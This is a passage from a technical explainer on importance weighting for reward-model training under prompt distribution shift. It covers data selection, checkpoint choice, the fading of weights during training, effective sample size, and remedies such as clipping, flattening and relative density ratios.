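4. Add random noise from a Gumbel distribution to each log weight, and keep the k texts with the highest totals.

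The last step quickly samples k texts without replacement, with probabilities proportional to the weights. On one machine with 96 processor cores, DSIR selected 100 million documents from the Pile, a public text collection, in 4.5 hours.

The model behind the scores treats words as independent, which isn't true of real text. If a term is twice as common in the target, each occurrence doubles the weight. A text that uses the term five times therefore gets 32 times the weight, although the later occurrences add little evidence about where the text came from.

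Xie and colleagues tested the selections by continuing to pretrain RoBERTa, an older language model, and then fine-tuning it on eight classification tasks. DSIR reached an average F1 score (a measure of classification accuracy) of 83.76, compared with 82.58 for random selection and 83.46 for expert-chosen collections. Selecting the texts that an ordinary classifier scored highest gave 83.65, so nearly all of the gain over random selection came from finding relevant text rather than from matching the target distribution.

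They also replaced the word-count models with classifiers that estimated the same ratio, which scored 83.15 and 83.19 even with regularization and calibration. The average gap of 0.6 points in favor of the word-count models is weak evidence against the classifier weights recommended earlier for prompts, because results on individual tasks varied by as much as eight points between runs.

Choosing the wrong target hurt performance more. When Xie and colleagues selected data for one task and tested on another, the worst selection target for each test task lowered F1 by 6% on average. A developer whose deployment sample is out of date or unrepresentative would face the same risk.

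*The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) points out that the method favours short documents, because the log-ratios are negative on average over the raw text and a typical document's score therefore falls as it gets longer. If the average is −0.02 per term, a typical text with 100 terms has a weight of e^(−2), or 0.14, while one with 1,000 terms has a weight of e^(−20), about two billionths. Xie and colleagues largely avoided this problem by using texts of equal length in their main comparisons, but the prompts in preference datasets vary widely in length.

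*The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* also tests a version that averages the log-ratios instead of adding them, which makes the selection depend less on length. For a text with m terms, averaging replaces w with w^(1/m). The result is useful for ranking texts, but it's no longer a density ratio, so a loss weighted by it doesn't estimate the deployment loss.

Sampling without replacement also suits pretraining better than preference data. Xie and colleagues kept 25 million examples from a collection of 1.6 billion, but preference datasets are much smaller, and developers usually want to keep most of the data. If DSIR's sampling step selected 500 of the 1,000 chat and coding pairs, it would take nearly all 100 coding pairs and about 400 chat pairs. Coding would make up about 20% of the selection instead of the intended 60%, even with perfect weights.

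Research on choosing training data has since moved towards using signals from the model being trained. *DataFlex* (Liang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides a common framework for comparing such methods on large language models. Its selection methods include several based on gradients or losses and others that compare the distributions of embeddings. Its only reweighting method uses losses, not density ratios. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the methods that updated their selection during training consistently beat training on the full dataset. Such methods may choose better examples, but most of them are not designed to reproduce a particular mix of prompts, which is the purpose of w(x).

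### Choosing a checkpoint

Choosing among the checkpoints saved during training by their average loss on held-out collected pairs can select the wrong one. Suppose one checkpoint has a loss of 0.58 on chat and 0.64 on coding, and a later one has 0.55 on chat and 0.70 on coding because it has begun to overfit the few coding pairs. The later checkpoint has a lower average loss on the collected mix, which is 90% chat (0.565 against 0.586), but a higher one on the deployment mix, which is 60% coding (0.640 against 0.616).

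Importance-weighted cross-validation corrects the choice by weighting the held-out losses. In the leave-one-out form that Kimura and Hino describe, the estimate is

(1/n) Σⱼ w(xⱼ) · (loss on pair j of the model trained without pair j).

With accurate weights, the only bias left in the leave-one-out estimate comes from training on n − 1 pairs instead of n. Leaving out one pair at a time would take far too much compute for a reward model, but the same weighting works with larger folds or a single held-out set. All the pairs on one prompt should go on the same side of the split, because otherwise the network would be tested on prompts it was trained on.

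The weights make the estimate noisier. With 2,000 held-out pairs in the chat-and-coding proportions, the effective sample size is about 530. If losses have a standard deviation of 0.6, the standard error is 0.026, slightly more than the difference between the two checkpoints above. Subtracting one checkpoint's loss from the other's on each pair before averaging reduces the noise, since both have high losses on many of the same pairs. If those differences have a standard deviation of 0.15, the standard error falls to about 0.007. Picking the best of many checkpoints makes the winner's estimated loss too low, so the developer needs a separate held-out set to report its performance.

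### How weights fade during training

Byrd and Lipton (2019) first cast doubt on weighting for large networks in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* They trained networks to tell cats from dogs on 5,000 pictures of each, multiplying the loss on one class by factors as small as 1/256. Early in training, the networks favoured the class with more weight, as expected. The difference then shrank, and after 1,000 epochs the share of test images they labelled as dogs showed no clear relation to the weights.

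Byrd and Lipton also compared individual predictions from models trained with 17 different weightings. For the average test image, 82% of these models gave the same label, compared with 78% of networks that had the same weighting but different random starting points. The 82% figure uses a majority vote over nine runs for each weighting, which removes some random variation, so the weights may still have had a small effect.

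They found the same pattern in text when they fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to recognize paraphrases, again with different class weights. Developers usually fine-tune BERT for three or four epochs, but the effect of the more extreme weights took over 100 epochs to settle. The weights therefore still mattered when most people would have stopped training.

A reward model classifies a training pair correctly when the lead, meaning the preferred response's score minus the rejected one's, is positive. If every lead is positive, doubling a linear model's parameters doubles every lead and lowers every loss. The loss therefore never reaches a minimum, and gradient descent keeps making the leads larger.

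When a lead Δ is large, the Bradley–Terry loss is approximately e^(−Δ), and a weight only shifts it:

w · e^(−Δ) = e^(−(Δ − log w)).

A weight of w therefore has the same effect as reducing the lead by log w. With weights of 6 for coding and 0.44 for chat, the reductions differ by log(13.5), or 2.6. This difference is large when typical leads are about 1, but minor when they have grown to 50.

Earlier theory showed that when a linear model is trained on separable data, the direction of its parameters approaches the maximum-margin solution, which makes the smallest lead as large as possible for parameters of a given size. This solution depends on which examples are in the dataset, not on how often each one occurs, so repeating a pair six times has no effect in the long run. Removing pairs can have a lasting effect, and Byrd and Lipton found one when they deleted part of one class. Drawing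 a new sample at every step only changes how often each pair appears, so the effect of this kind of resampling should fade as it does with reweighting.

Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, proved that weighted training of a linear model on separable data converges to the same maximum-margin direction for any weights within fixed positive limits. After t steps, the remaining distance is at most of order C/log t, where only C depends on the weights. Halving that bound requires squaring the number of steps, such as going from a thousand to a million. The weights can therefore influence a model for a long time even when they don't change the direction it converges to.

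Xu and colleagues found a different result for data that no linear model can separate, where the model has to get some examples wrong and the weights affect which ones. They divided the data into a separable part and a remainder, and showed that the weights permanently determine the solution on the remainder.

When a network has memorized its training pairs, the weights lose their influence, but the network may still be wrong about new coding prompts, which is the problem the weights were meant to fix. This differs from the well-specified case, where weights don't matter because one model is right for every kind of prompt.

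### Regularization and a different loss

Byrd and Lipton tested whether regularization, which discourages overfitting, could preserve the effect of the weights. An L2 penalty, which penalizes large parameters, restored some of it by stopping the leads from growing without limit. Dropout, which switches off hidden units at random during training, did not. The weights also still had an effect after 1,000 epochs in a network with batch normalization, which rescales the signals inside the network, but not when batch normalization was removed. Byrd and Lipton objected that relying on regularization makes the strength of the correction depend on a setting unrelated to the prompt shift. Even with a perfectly calculated w(x), a developer could get a different correction from each choice of penalty.

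Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2022), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, traced the problem to the loss instead of the size of the network. They replaced the exponential tail with one that falls more slowly, such as 1/Δ for large leads. If every lead grows by a factor s, the weighted loss becomes

Σᵢ wᵢ/(sΔᵢ) = (1/s) Σᵢ wᵢ/Δᵢ.

The growth shrinks all the terms by the same factor, so their relative weights don't change. For linear models, Wang and colleagues proved that the limiting direction then depends on the weights.

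They also trained neural networks on two image datasets until the networks classified every training example correctly. With importance weights, networks trained with the new loss were up to 9 percentage points more accurate than those trained with the standard one. Raising the weights to a power greater than 1 improved accuracy further. In their theoretical example with a loss of 1/Δ, the right weight for the rarer class was the cube of the usual ratio, so a 10-to-1 imbalance required a weight of about 1,000. Such weights would be hazardous for preference data with noisy labels.

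Two simpler remedies did well in the same experiments: stopping early, at the checkpoint with the best weighted validation accuracy, improved results with both losses, and discarding examples from the larger groups was a strong baseline. The new loss has a further drawback for reward models, since a score difference no longer equals the log-odds of a preference. When the preferred response scores 10 higher, the new loss is also still 0.1, compared with 0.00005 for the Bradley–Terry loss, so training keeps widening the score difference on pairs the model already ranks correctly with great confidence.

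### Work from 2025 and 2026

Recent studies have focused on the period between the first training steps and complete memorization. In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) trained a small network on four handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with 10 each. Without loss weights, the network learned to tell the two common digits apart by step 40 but took until step 183 to do the same for the two rare ones. With loss weights, it had made balanced progress on all four by step 70.

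They explain this with a simplified model in which the network learns each distinction at a speed that depends on how many examples show it. If common classes have ten times as many examples as rare ones, distinctions between common classes take about a third as long to learn. Their weights, which use the square root of the usual ratio (a form of flattening), make the speeds roughly equal. The model reaches the same final solution with or without weights, so the weights help only if training stops before that point. The model uses squared error instead of the logistic loss, but the digit experiment, which used the standard classification loss, showed the same order of learning.

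Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, studied a case that is closer to some reward models, in which a developer freezes a large network and retrains only its last layer. With d inputs to that layer and n training examples, let δ = d/n. A reward model with 4,096 inputs to its scoring layer and about 20,000 pairs has δ = 0.2. At such values the data are frequently inseparable, so weights keep their effect, but the classical ratio is too small. To equalize the errors on two classes, Stromberg and colleagues derived a weight for the rarer class of

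ratio + (ratio − 1) · δ/(2π − δ),

where π is the rarer class's share of the data and the ratio is (1 − π)/π. If that class makes up 20% of the data and δ = 0.2, the best weight is 7 instead of 4. The correction disappears as n grows.

They also compared weighting with discarding examples from the larger class until the classes were equal. In the same example, with class centres four standard deviations apart, their formulas give an error of 5.5% for weighting and 9.1% for discarding. Wang and colleagues found that discarding works well, but in a different setting. Discarding helps when a network has memorized its data, because weights no longer work there. In a model that can't memorize, it mostly wastes examples. Stromberg and colleagues derived the larger weight for squared error and for the class with the higher error, so it doesn't directly apply to a reward model's average deployment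 loss.

All of these experiments weighted examples by class, whereas prompt weights depend on the input. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (Vo, 2025) attempted a more relevant test by training networks to distinguish animals from vehicles and changing the ratio of cats to dogs, or cars to trucks, between training and testing. The weighted networks did no better than the others, but every method had a validation accuracy of about 50.3%, which is chance. The networks had not learned the task, so we can't tell from this result whether weights would have helped.

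### What follows for reward models

The theory that the effect of importance weights fades during training applies to the Bradley–Terry loss, because this loss is the logistic loss of a score difference. For a linear reward model, "separable" means that one set of parameters ranks every training pair as labeled. A large network could do this by memorizing the labels, except where two judges gave opposite labels to the same pair.

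Importance weights can have little effect even when the labels are noisy. Byrd and Lipton flipped 5% of the labels in one experiment, but the network learned the wrong labels too, so the weights still had little effect. Preference labels are much noisier. In the summarization data described earlier, labelers and researchers disagreed on about a quarter of comparisons. A network would need to memorize a great many arbitrary judgements to separate such data, which takes more training but is possible.

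Short training gives better protection. Developers often train reward models for only about one epoch to limit overfitting. The example configurations in Liang and colleagues also use one epoch, though for other kinds of language-model training. In a single pass, the network takes each step on pairs it hasn't seen, so it can't yet have memorized them. If it is 75% confident in a typical preference, the lead is about 1.1, and the shift of 2.6 between coding and chat weights is large by comparison. So fading is unlikely to be the main problem for a reward model trained in the usual way. In the earlier experiment, learned weights lowered a half-billion-parameter reward model's loss by about 15%, which also suggests that weights can matter at that scale.

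Short training gives weights a use that the classical theory doesn't cover. Shimodaira showed that a well-specified model doesn't need them, given enough data, but that result applies to the model that minimizes the loss, and one epoch may end well before training reaches it. The network may have learned what chat users prefer and only begun to learn what coding users prefer, even if it has the capacity for both. Extra weight on coding would speed up the learning of coding preferences, as in Zhao and Thrampoulidis's experiment.

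However, a single nominal epoch can repeat data many times. If annotators rank nine responses to a prompt, they produce 36 pairs, and each response appears in eight of them. Shuffling these pairs through the dataset trains the network on the same response eight times and the same prompt up to 36 times in one epoch. Keeping all the pairs for a prompt in one batch avoids this. Resampling also repeats heavily weighted pairs, so the network may memorize them while its average training accuracy still looks normal.

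A useful check is to compare training and held-out accuracy separately for pairs with small, medium and large weights. If both are near 75% in every group, the weights are probably still affecting training. If training accuracy on the most heavily weighted pairs approaches 100% while held-out accuracy on similar prompts stays at 75%, the network has memorized those pairs, and more epochs will mostly increase overfitting. Stopping earlier, based on the weighted validation loss, is then better than increasing the weights.

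For most reward models, reweighting with a fixed mix of prompts in each batch is a sensible default because it uses every pair and keeps the training steps fairly even. If large weights make training unstable, resampling afresh at each step is an alternative. Thinning makes sense mainly when the over-represented prompts are so plentiful that discarding most of them does little harm.

A developer can also test whether the weights affect the reward model by using a version of Byrd and Lipton's comparison. The developer trains several reward models with weights and several without, using different random seeds, and has each one choose between two responses to each prompt in a sample from deployment, which requires no human labels. If a weighted and an unweighted model disagree no more often than two unweighted models do, the weights have had no detectable effect on the choices, and training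 for fewer epochs or strengthening the L2 penalty may restore an effect. If they disagree more often, the weights have changed the reward model, and the weighted validation loss can help show whether the change is an improvement.

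## Variance and the methods that limit it

Weights that change a reward model also make it less precise, because a few heavily weighted pairs can determine much of the result. The loss of precision is moderate when the two sets of prompts differ in one simple feature, but slight differences in hundreds of features may reduce the effective sample size to a tiny fraction of the dataset. Most remedies shrink the largest weights, so they correct for less of the prompt shift.

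### Effective sample size

Suppose that the losses on n collected pairs are independent and all have variance s². Their ordinary average has variance s²/n. The weighted average, Σwᵢ·lossᵢ / Σwᵢ, has variance

s² · Σwᵢ² / (Σwᵢ)².

This equals the variance of an ordinary average over n_eff pairs, where

n_eff = (Σwᵢ)² / Σwᵢ².

This is the general form of the effective sample size used in earlier sections. It equals n when all the weights are equal and falls to 1 when one pair has all the weight.

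Dividing n_eff by n gives the square of the average weight over the average squared weight. In a large dataset the average weight approaches 1 and the average squared weight approaches E_p[w²], so the effective share of the data approaches

n_eff / n → 1/E_p[w²] = 1/(1 + χ²).

Here χ² is the chi-squared divergence, Σ (q(x) − p(x))²/p(x), which is also the variance of the weights over the collected prompts.

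In the chat-and-coding example, where the weights are 0.44 and 6, E_p[w²] = 0.9 × 0.44² + 0.1 × 6² ≈ 3.78. The effective share is 26%, so 10,000 pairs have an effective sample size of about 2,650. Coding pairs make up a tenth of the data but contribute 3.6 of the 3.78.

The formula assumes that the loss varies equally on every kind of prompt. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, give the exact variance of the weighted loss when the sum is divided by n:

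(E_q[w · loss²] − E_q[loss]²) / n.

Large weights add more variance on pairs with high losses. A reward model often has its highest losses on prompts that are rare in the collected data, and these prompts also have large weights, so the effective sample size n_eff can understate the variance.

### Growth with the number of features

A calculation with two Gaussian distributions shows how quickly the effective share can fall. Let the collected prompts have d independent features, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and let every feature have mean 0.3 in deployment. One feature on its own is a poor guide to where a prompt came from, since the best classifier would be right only 56% of the time. For that one feature the average squared weight is e^0.09, or about 1.094. Independent features multiply, so

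E_p[w²] = exp(0.09d).

| Features | E_p[w²] | Best classifier's accuracy | Effective size of 10,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.5 | 68% | about 4,100 |
| 100 | 8,100 | 93% | about 1 |
| 768 | 10³⁰ | 99.998% | (none) |

Many text embeddings have 768 dimensions, but the calculation is only an illustration. The dimensions of a real embedding are correlated, many may not shift at all, and others may shift by much more than 0.3.

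Chen and colleagues describe the same growth along a sequence. If the ratios at each step are independent and have the same distribution, the average squared weight of a sequence equals the average squared ratio of one step raised to the power of the sequence's length. An average squared ratio of only 1.02 per token would become an average squared weight of about 72,000 over 565 tokens, the average length of a HelpSteer3 prompt. Tokens in real text depend on one another, so this calculation, too, shows only the direction of the effect.

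The average squared weight can also be infinite even when every individual weight is finite. With one Gaussian feature, this happens when its variance in deployment is at least twice its variance in the collected data. The effective share then shrinks towards zero as the dataset grows.

### How many pairs a full correction needs

The average squared weight can exaggerate the problem, because a few enormous weights can dominate it. According to *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020), a sample much larger than E_p[w²] is enough to estimate any bounded quantity accurately. Chatterjee and Diaconis showed that a smaller sample will often do. The number they found is about

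exp(KL(q ‖ p)),

where KL(q ‖ p) is again the average of log w(x) over deployment prompts. If the log weights of deployment prompts cluster around this average, a sample somewhat larger than exp(KL) is sufficient and a somewhat smaller one fails. "Somewhat" is on a logarithmic scale, so it can mean a factor of a hundred.

A prompt with weight w is w times rarer in the collected data than in deployment. If 30% of deployment traffic has weights above n, a dataset of n prompts will contain at most 0.3 such prompts on average. A dataset smaller than exp(KL) therefore tends to have no examples of the prompts that make up most of the traffic, and reweighting the prompts it does contain cannot make up for the missing ones.

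In *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026) consider a series of problems that become harder as the sample size n grows. They prove that the estimate converges if and only if w(x)/n tends to zero for deployment prompts. Setting n equal to exp(KL) isn't quite enough, because in the Gaussian example half of the deployment prompts would still have weights above n.

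With 100 features, exp(KL) is about 90, but the sample size n would have to be about 36,000 for 98% of deployment prompts to have weights below n. With 768 features, the two figures are about 10¹⁵ and 10²². Both are far below 10³⁰ but still far larger than any preference dataset. In the chat-and-coding example, exp(KL) is 2.1, so sample size doesn't prevent a full correction.

*Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) proposes an effective sample size equal to n divided by the exponential of the same divergence, measured between the normalized weights and equal weights. In the chat-and-coding example, this gives 47% instead of 26%. The 26% is the right figure for standard errors, but the divergence-based version is less sensitive to a few extreme weights and remains meaningful when E_p[w²] is infinite.

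### Learning bounds

These results concern the estimated loss of one fixed reward model. Training compares many possible models and picks the one that has the lowest weighted loss, so that loss has to be accurate for all of them at once.

For a fixed model whose loss never exceeds C, the standard error of the weighted loss is at most C·√(E_p[w²]/n). In *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010) proved guarantees for learning that also depend on the second moment of the weights, E_p[w²], and allow unbounded weights as long as it is finite. They relate this condition to the Rényi divergences, a family of measures of how much two distributions differ. The relevant one is log E_p[w²], which is 1.33 for chat and coding.

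Ackermann and colleagues proved a bound specifically for Bradley–Terry reward models. Let θ_w be the parameters that minimize the weighted loss on n pairs, and θ* the best parameters for deployment. With probability at least 1 − δ,

L_q(θ_w) − L_q(θ*) ≤ 4W·R_n(F) + W·C·√((2/n)·log(2/δ)).

L_q is the deployment loss, W is the largest possible weight and C is the largest possible loss. R_n(F) is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the model's score differences can fit random labels on n pairs. The proof starts from the unweighted bound. Weighting a loss by at most W multiplies its largest value and its sensitivity to score changes by at most W, so both terms of the bound grow by a factor of W. Ackermann and colleagues stated the result for weights on responses, but the argument also holds for prompt weights between 0 and W, provided they are the true ratios.

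Suppose two scores never differ by more than 2, so that C is 2.13, and δ is 0.05. With 10,000 pairs, the last term is 0.06 for W = 1 and 0.35 for W = 6. A model that gives every response the same score has a loss of 0.69, so a term of 0.35 makes the guarantee weak even before adding the complexity term. Bringing the last term back to 0.06 would take 36 times as many pairs, but judging by the second moment, about four times as many would restore the precision. The bound is pessimistic because it assumes a weight of 6 for every pair, when 90% of them have a weight of 0.44.

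This bound's main use is to show that weighted training converges to the best available model as n grows, if the model class has limited complexity. Unweighted training of a misspecified model has no such guarantee. The bound doesn't apply to the Gaussian example, because the weights there have no maximum, but the results of Cortes and colleagues do apply, because the second moment is finite.

### Clipping

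The most direct remedy is to replace every weight above a limit c with c itself. Chen and colleagues, who call this truncation, describe its cost as bias in the tail. The weighted loss becomes

E_p[min(w, c) · loss] = E_q[loss] − E_p[max(w − c, 0) · loss],

which is never higher than the deployment loss, because the missing term can't be negative. The missing part comes entirely from the prompts that were most under-represented in the dataset.

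Clipping the coding weight at 3 reduces coding's share of the total weight from 60% to 43%. The fitted θ rises from −0.19 to 0.13, so the model again scores longer responses higher. In return, the effective share of the data rises from 26% to 45%.

Clipping the weights at c keeps the average squared weight at or below c, whatever the number of features, but it can also remove most of the correction. With 768 Gaussian features and a limit of 20, the average clipped weight over the collection distribution is only about 0.0001, so clipping removes 99.99% of the deployment distribution from the weighted loss. Dividing the weights by this average would bring their mean back to 1, but they would still represent only the tiny region where the two distributions overlap. The average weight after clipping and before any rescaling is therefore worth recording. In the coding example it is 0.7, so clipping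 removed 30% of the deployment mass.

### Self-normalization

A self-normalized estimate divides the weighted sum by Σwᵢ instead of n. Over a whole training set, this only multiplies the loss by a constant, so it doesn't change the best parameters, but dividing by the total weight of each small batch does. Self-normalization matters more when a developer estimates the deployment loss of a finished model.

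Dividing by the total weight instead of n cancels some of the chance variation in which prompts the sample contains. If a sample has 12% coding pairs instead of 10%, the weighted sum is too large partly because the total weight is too large, and dividing by that total corrects for it. If the loss averages 0.5 on chat and 0.7 on coding, with a standard deviation of 0.6 within each, the standard error with 1,000 held-out pairs is about 0.053 when dividing by n and 0.037 when dividing by the total weight.

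The estimate is slightly biased, because the numerator and denominator vary together. The bias is approximately

−E_p[w² · (loss − E_q[loss])] / n.

In this example the bias is about −0.0003, which is negligible next to the standard error. The bias shrinks as 1/n and the standard error as 1/√n, so the bias matters even less with more data. But clipping at a fixed limit leaves the same bias however large the dataset becomes.

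Self-normalization doesn't help when the dataset is too small to contain the important prompts. Chatterjee and Diaconis proved that it also needs about exp(KL) examples. In a case they constructed, the goal is to estimate the share of deployment traffic with weights below some high threshold. If the collected sample happens to contain only such prompts, the self-normalized estimate is exactly 100%, even if the true share is close to zero. A self-normalized weighted loss has the same weakness. It always lies between the lowest and highest losses in the sample, so it can look reasonable even when the sample leaves out most of the deployment traffic.

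### Flattening

Flattening raises each weight to a power η between 0 and 1. With η = 0 every pair counts equally, and with η = 1 the full correction applies. At η = 0.5, the chat weight becomes 0.67 and the coding weight becomes 2.45.

Once the weights are rescaled to average 1, training on w(x)^η is the same as full weighting towards a distribution proportional to

p(x)^(1−η) · q(x)^η.

This distribution lies between the collection and deployment distributions. For η = 0.5, it has 29% coding prompts, compared with 10% in the collected data and 60% in deployment traffic. The bias from flattening the weights therefore amounts to training for a different mix of users. Unlike clipping, flattening also raises the small weights. The weight on chat prompts rises from 0.44 to 0.67, and the ratio of the coding weight to the chat weight falls from 13.5 to 3.7.

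In the Gaussian example, the intermediate distribution has a mean of 0.3η in each feature, and the inverse of the effective share falls from exp(0.09d) to exp(0.09η²d). With 768 features, keeping an effective share of 10% requires η of about 0.18, so the weights correct for only 18% of the shift in each feature. Flattening can always produce stable weights, but where the overlap is poor, it does so by keeping the intermediate distribution close to the collected data. Ackermann and colleagues used η = 0.001 for response weights, which are products over all the tokens in two responses.

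### The relative density ratio

Yamada, Suzuki and colleagues (2011), in *Relative Density-Ratio Estimation for Robust Distribution Comparison*, replaced the denominator of the ratio with a mixture of the two distributions:

w_β(x) = q(x) / [(1 − β)p(x) + βq(x)] = w(x) / [1 − β + βw(x)].

With β = 0 this is the ordinary ratio, and with β = 1 every weight is 1. For any β above 0, the weight can't exceed 1/β. At β = 0.1, a weight of 6 becomes 4, a weight of 99 becomes 9.2, and a weight of a million becomes just under 10. The formula compresses large weights gradually, whereas clipping leaves weights below the limit unchanged.

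Kimura and Hino write λ for β. Ackermann and colleagues attach their parameter α to the collection distribution, so their α = 0.9 corresponds to β = 0.1.

Clipping and flattening both start from an estimate of w(x), with all its errors. The relative ratio can be estimated directly, and Yamada and colleagues note that it is always smoother than the ordinary ratio, which helps the estimate converge faster. The least-squares method described earlier needs only one change, which is to average the squared error over the mixture instead of the collected prompts. The quantity to minimize becomes

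½(1 − β)E_p[ŵ(x)²] + ½βE_q[ŵ(x)²] − E_q[ŵ(x)].

The extra term penalizes very large estimates on deployment prompts, where the ordinary method imposes no penalty unless similar prompts exist in the dataset.

With a classifier the calculation is even simpler. If a share β of its training prompts come from deployment, its probability c(x) that a prompt came from deployment satisfies

w_β(x) = c(x)/β.

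To use β = 0.1, a developer can mix nine collected prompts with each deployment prompt, train the classifier and multiply its probabilities by 10. The relative weight does not require dividing by 1 − c(x), so an error that moves c(x) from 0.99 to 0.995 changes it only from 9.90 to 9.95. The same error would roughly double the ordinary weight.

The bias again falls mainly on under-represented prompts. The average of w_β · loss over the collected data equals an average over deployment in which each prompt's loss is multiplied by 1/(1 − β + βw). With β = 0.1, this factor is 1.06 for a chat prompt and 0.67 for a coding prompt. The relative weights therefore average less than 1 over the collected prompts (0.82 in this example), so failing the usual check that weights average 1 does not by itself indicate an estimation error.

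The bias disappears if the labelled data actually come from the mixture in the relative ratio's denominator. If a developer replaces 10% of the preference pairs with newly labelled pairs on randomly sampled deployment prompts, the relative ratio is the exact importance weight for the combined dataset. Coding then makes up 15% of the prompts and has a weight of 4, and the effective share rises from 26% to 39%. With 10% of the labelled data drawn this way, no exact weight can exceed 10, however large the weights were before.

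### Comparing the remedies

The table applies these methods to the chat-and-coding example. As before, θ is the score advantage that the model gives to the longer response.

| Weights | Chat weight | Coding weight | Coding's share of the total | θ | Effective share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 10% | 0.78 | 100% |
| Flattened, η = 0.5 | 0.67 | 2.45 | 29% | 0.39 | 71% |
| Relative, β = 0.1 | 0.47 | 4 | 49% | 0.03 | 38% |
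| Full | 0.44 | 6 | 60% | −0.19 | 26% |

The relative weights give most of the correction and recover some precision, while the flattened weights give less than half of the correction. A larger η would also have given more correction, so this doesn't make the relative ratio a better method. The two methods differ mainly when weights are extreme. Flattening turns a weight of a million into 1,000 at η = 0.5, but a relative weight at β = 0.1 stays below 10. Kimura and Hino also consider the relative ratio more stable to compute, because it doesn't require the ordinary ratio. Using both methods adds a second setting to tune for little reason. Ackermann and colleagues combined them but acknowledged that this can be considered redundant.

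### Choosing the setting

The best β depends on the amount of data and the flexibility of the model. With relative weights at β = 0.1, the one-parameter model's deployment loss levels off about 0.006 above the best it can achieve as the dataset grows. Full weights avoid this bias but have more sampling error, which adds roughly 1/(2n_eff) to the loss for each parameter that the data have to determine. If the bias stays the same, full weights therefore give a lower loss once there are more than about 100 pairs per parameter. A modest bias can thus be worth accepting with a small dataset but not with a large one. This calculation can't be used to choose β for a real reward model, because the number of parameters in a large network is a poor guide to how many the data determine.

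A developer can train with several settings and compare the results by importance-weighted cross-validation. One candidate should be training without weights, since that may work best. The validation loss should use the full weights even when training doesn't, because flattened validation weights would favour whichever model suits the flattened mix of prompts. The variance of full weights is also easier to tolerate in validation, where the loss is only used to compare a few finished models.

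When full weights are too variable even for validation on the old data, a developer can choose the setting using a small labelled target set, which gives a direct estimate of the deployment loss without weights. If no such set is available, the developer could pick the setting that gives a certain effective share, such as 30%. This controls the variance but doesn't account for the bias, so the developer should also check the balance of the weighted prompts.

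### When the effective sample size misleads

A high effective sample size shows that the weights in the dataset are fairly equal, but they can be equal because the prompts that would have had the largest weights are missing from the dataset.

Suppose that questions about immigration forms make up 20% of deployment traffic but only one in 100,000 prompts from the collection process, and that the other prompts have the same relative frequencies in both. The correct weights are 20,000 for immigration questions and 0.8 for everything else. A dataset of 10,000 pairs has about a 90% chance of containing no immigration question. All its weights are then 0.8, and the effective sample size is a perfect 10,000. But E_p[w²] is about 4,000, so the large-sample formula gives an effective size of only 2.5. (If the collection process could never produce these questions, the ratio wouldn't exist, a problem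 that the next section takes up.)

Chatterjee and Diaconis made a broader criticism of checks based on the estimated variance of a weighted average. They proved that for any tolerance there is a sample size by which such a check will probably have passed, whatever the two distributions are. Since some problems need far larger samples than others, a check with this property can't be reliable. Their upper limit on that sample size is extremely large, so the theorem has little bearing on real datasets. They also had no proof for self-normalized checks such as n_eff.

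In their simulation, which is more relevant to practice, they drew up to a million samples from a binomial distribution with 100 trials and a success probability of 0.5, and weighted them towards a success probability of 0.7. The same numbers would describe prompts with 100 independent yes-or-no features, each present in half of the collected prompts and 70% of deployment prompts. They estimated the average weight, which they knew to be 1. The estimated standard error stayed fairly small at all sample sizes, even those where the actual error was large.

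As an alternative, they suggest using the largest weight's share of the total, averaged over repeated samples. A value below a threshold such as 0.01 suggests that the sample is large enough. In the binomial simulation, this measure correctly identified small samples as inadequate. But they also give a counterexample, much like the immigration questions, in which half of the target distribution's probability is on one rarely sampled point. Until that point appears in the sample, all the weights are equal, so the measure can fall below the threshold even though the sample is too small.

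Deployment prompts can reveal what the collected prompts miss. As Beh and colleagues use in their analysis, the average squared weight under the sampling distribution equals the average weight under the target:

E_p[w²] = Σ p(x) · w(x)² = Σ q(x) · w(x) = E_q[w].

A developer can therefore calculate the same quantity from either set of prompts. In the chat-and-coding example, both give 3.78. In the immigration example, the squared weights in the dataset average 0.64, while the weights of deployment prompts average about 4,000. A classifier trained without any collected immigration questions can't reliably distinguish a weight of 20,000 from one of 200,000, but either value would make the two averages differ enough to reveal the problem. Counting the deployment prompts with weights near or above n also helps, because the dataset probably has few or no examples like them.

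Even when the two averages agree, both may be too low. Regularization shrinks large weights before anyone calculates n_eff. In the earlier least-squares example, the penalty that halved the coding weight raises the effective share from 26% to 42%, but only because the weights now correct for less of the shift. Omitting the changed feature from the summary has the same effect. A developer should therefore read the effective sample size together with the average weight and the balance checks, and investigate any sudden improvement in it.

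## Deployment prompts with no counterpart in the collected data

Suppose that the collection process in the immigration example could never produce an immigration question, although such questions still make up 20% of deployment traffic. Then p(x) is zero for all of them and the ratio q(x)/p(x) doesn't exist. No other choice of weight solves the problem, because weighting multiplies the loss on a labelled pair, and here there is no pair to multiply. With correct weights on everything else, the weighted loss is

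E_p[w(x) · loss] = Σ q(x) · E[loss | x], summed over prompts with p(x) > 0.

This is the deployment loss without the immigration questions. The reward model will still score answers to them, but those scores will depend entirely on how it extrapolates from other prompts.

### Three levels of weak support

In their survey, Chen and colleagues distinguish missing support, thin overlap and mutual singularity. They write about sequences in general, but all three occur with prompts.

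Support is missing when deployment produces prompts that the collection process could not have produced. An English-only dataset has this problem if some users write in Swahili. A dataset whose prompts stop at 4,000 tokens has it if users run the assistant as an agent, since the transcript of its tool calls can be ten times as long. Cutoff dates also cause this problem. For example, the General and STEM prompts in HelpSteer3 cannot be about events after April 2024.

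Overlap is thin when every deployment prompt could appear in the collected data but the weights have no upper bound, which causes the variance described in the previous section. An upper bound of 20,000, as with the rare immigration questions, is hardly better in practice.

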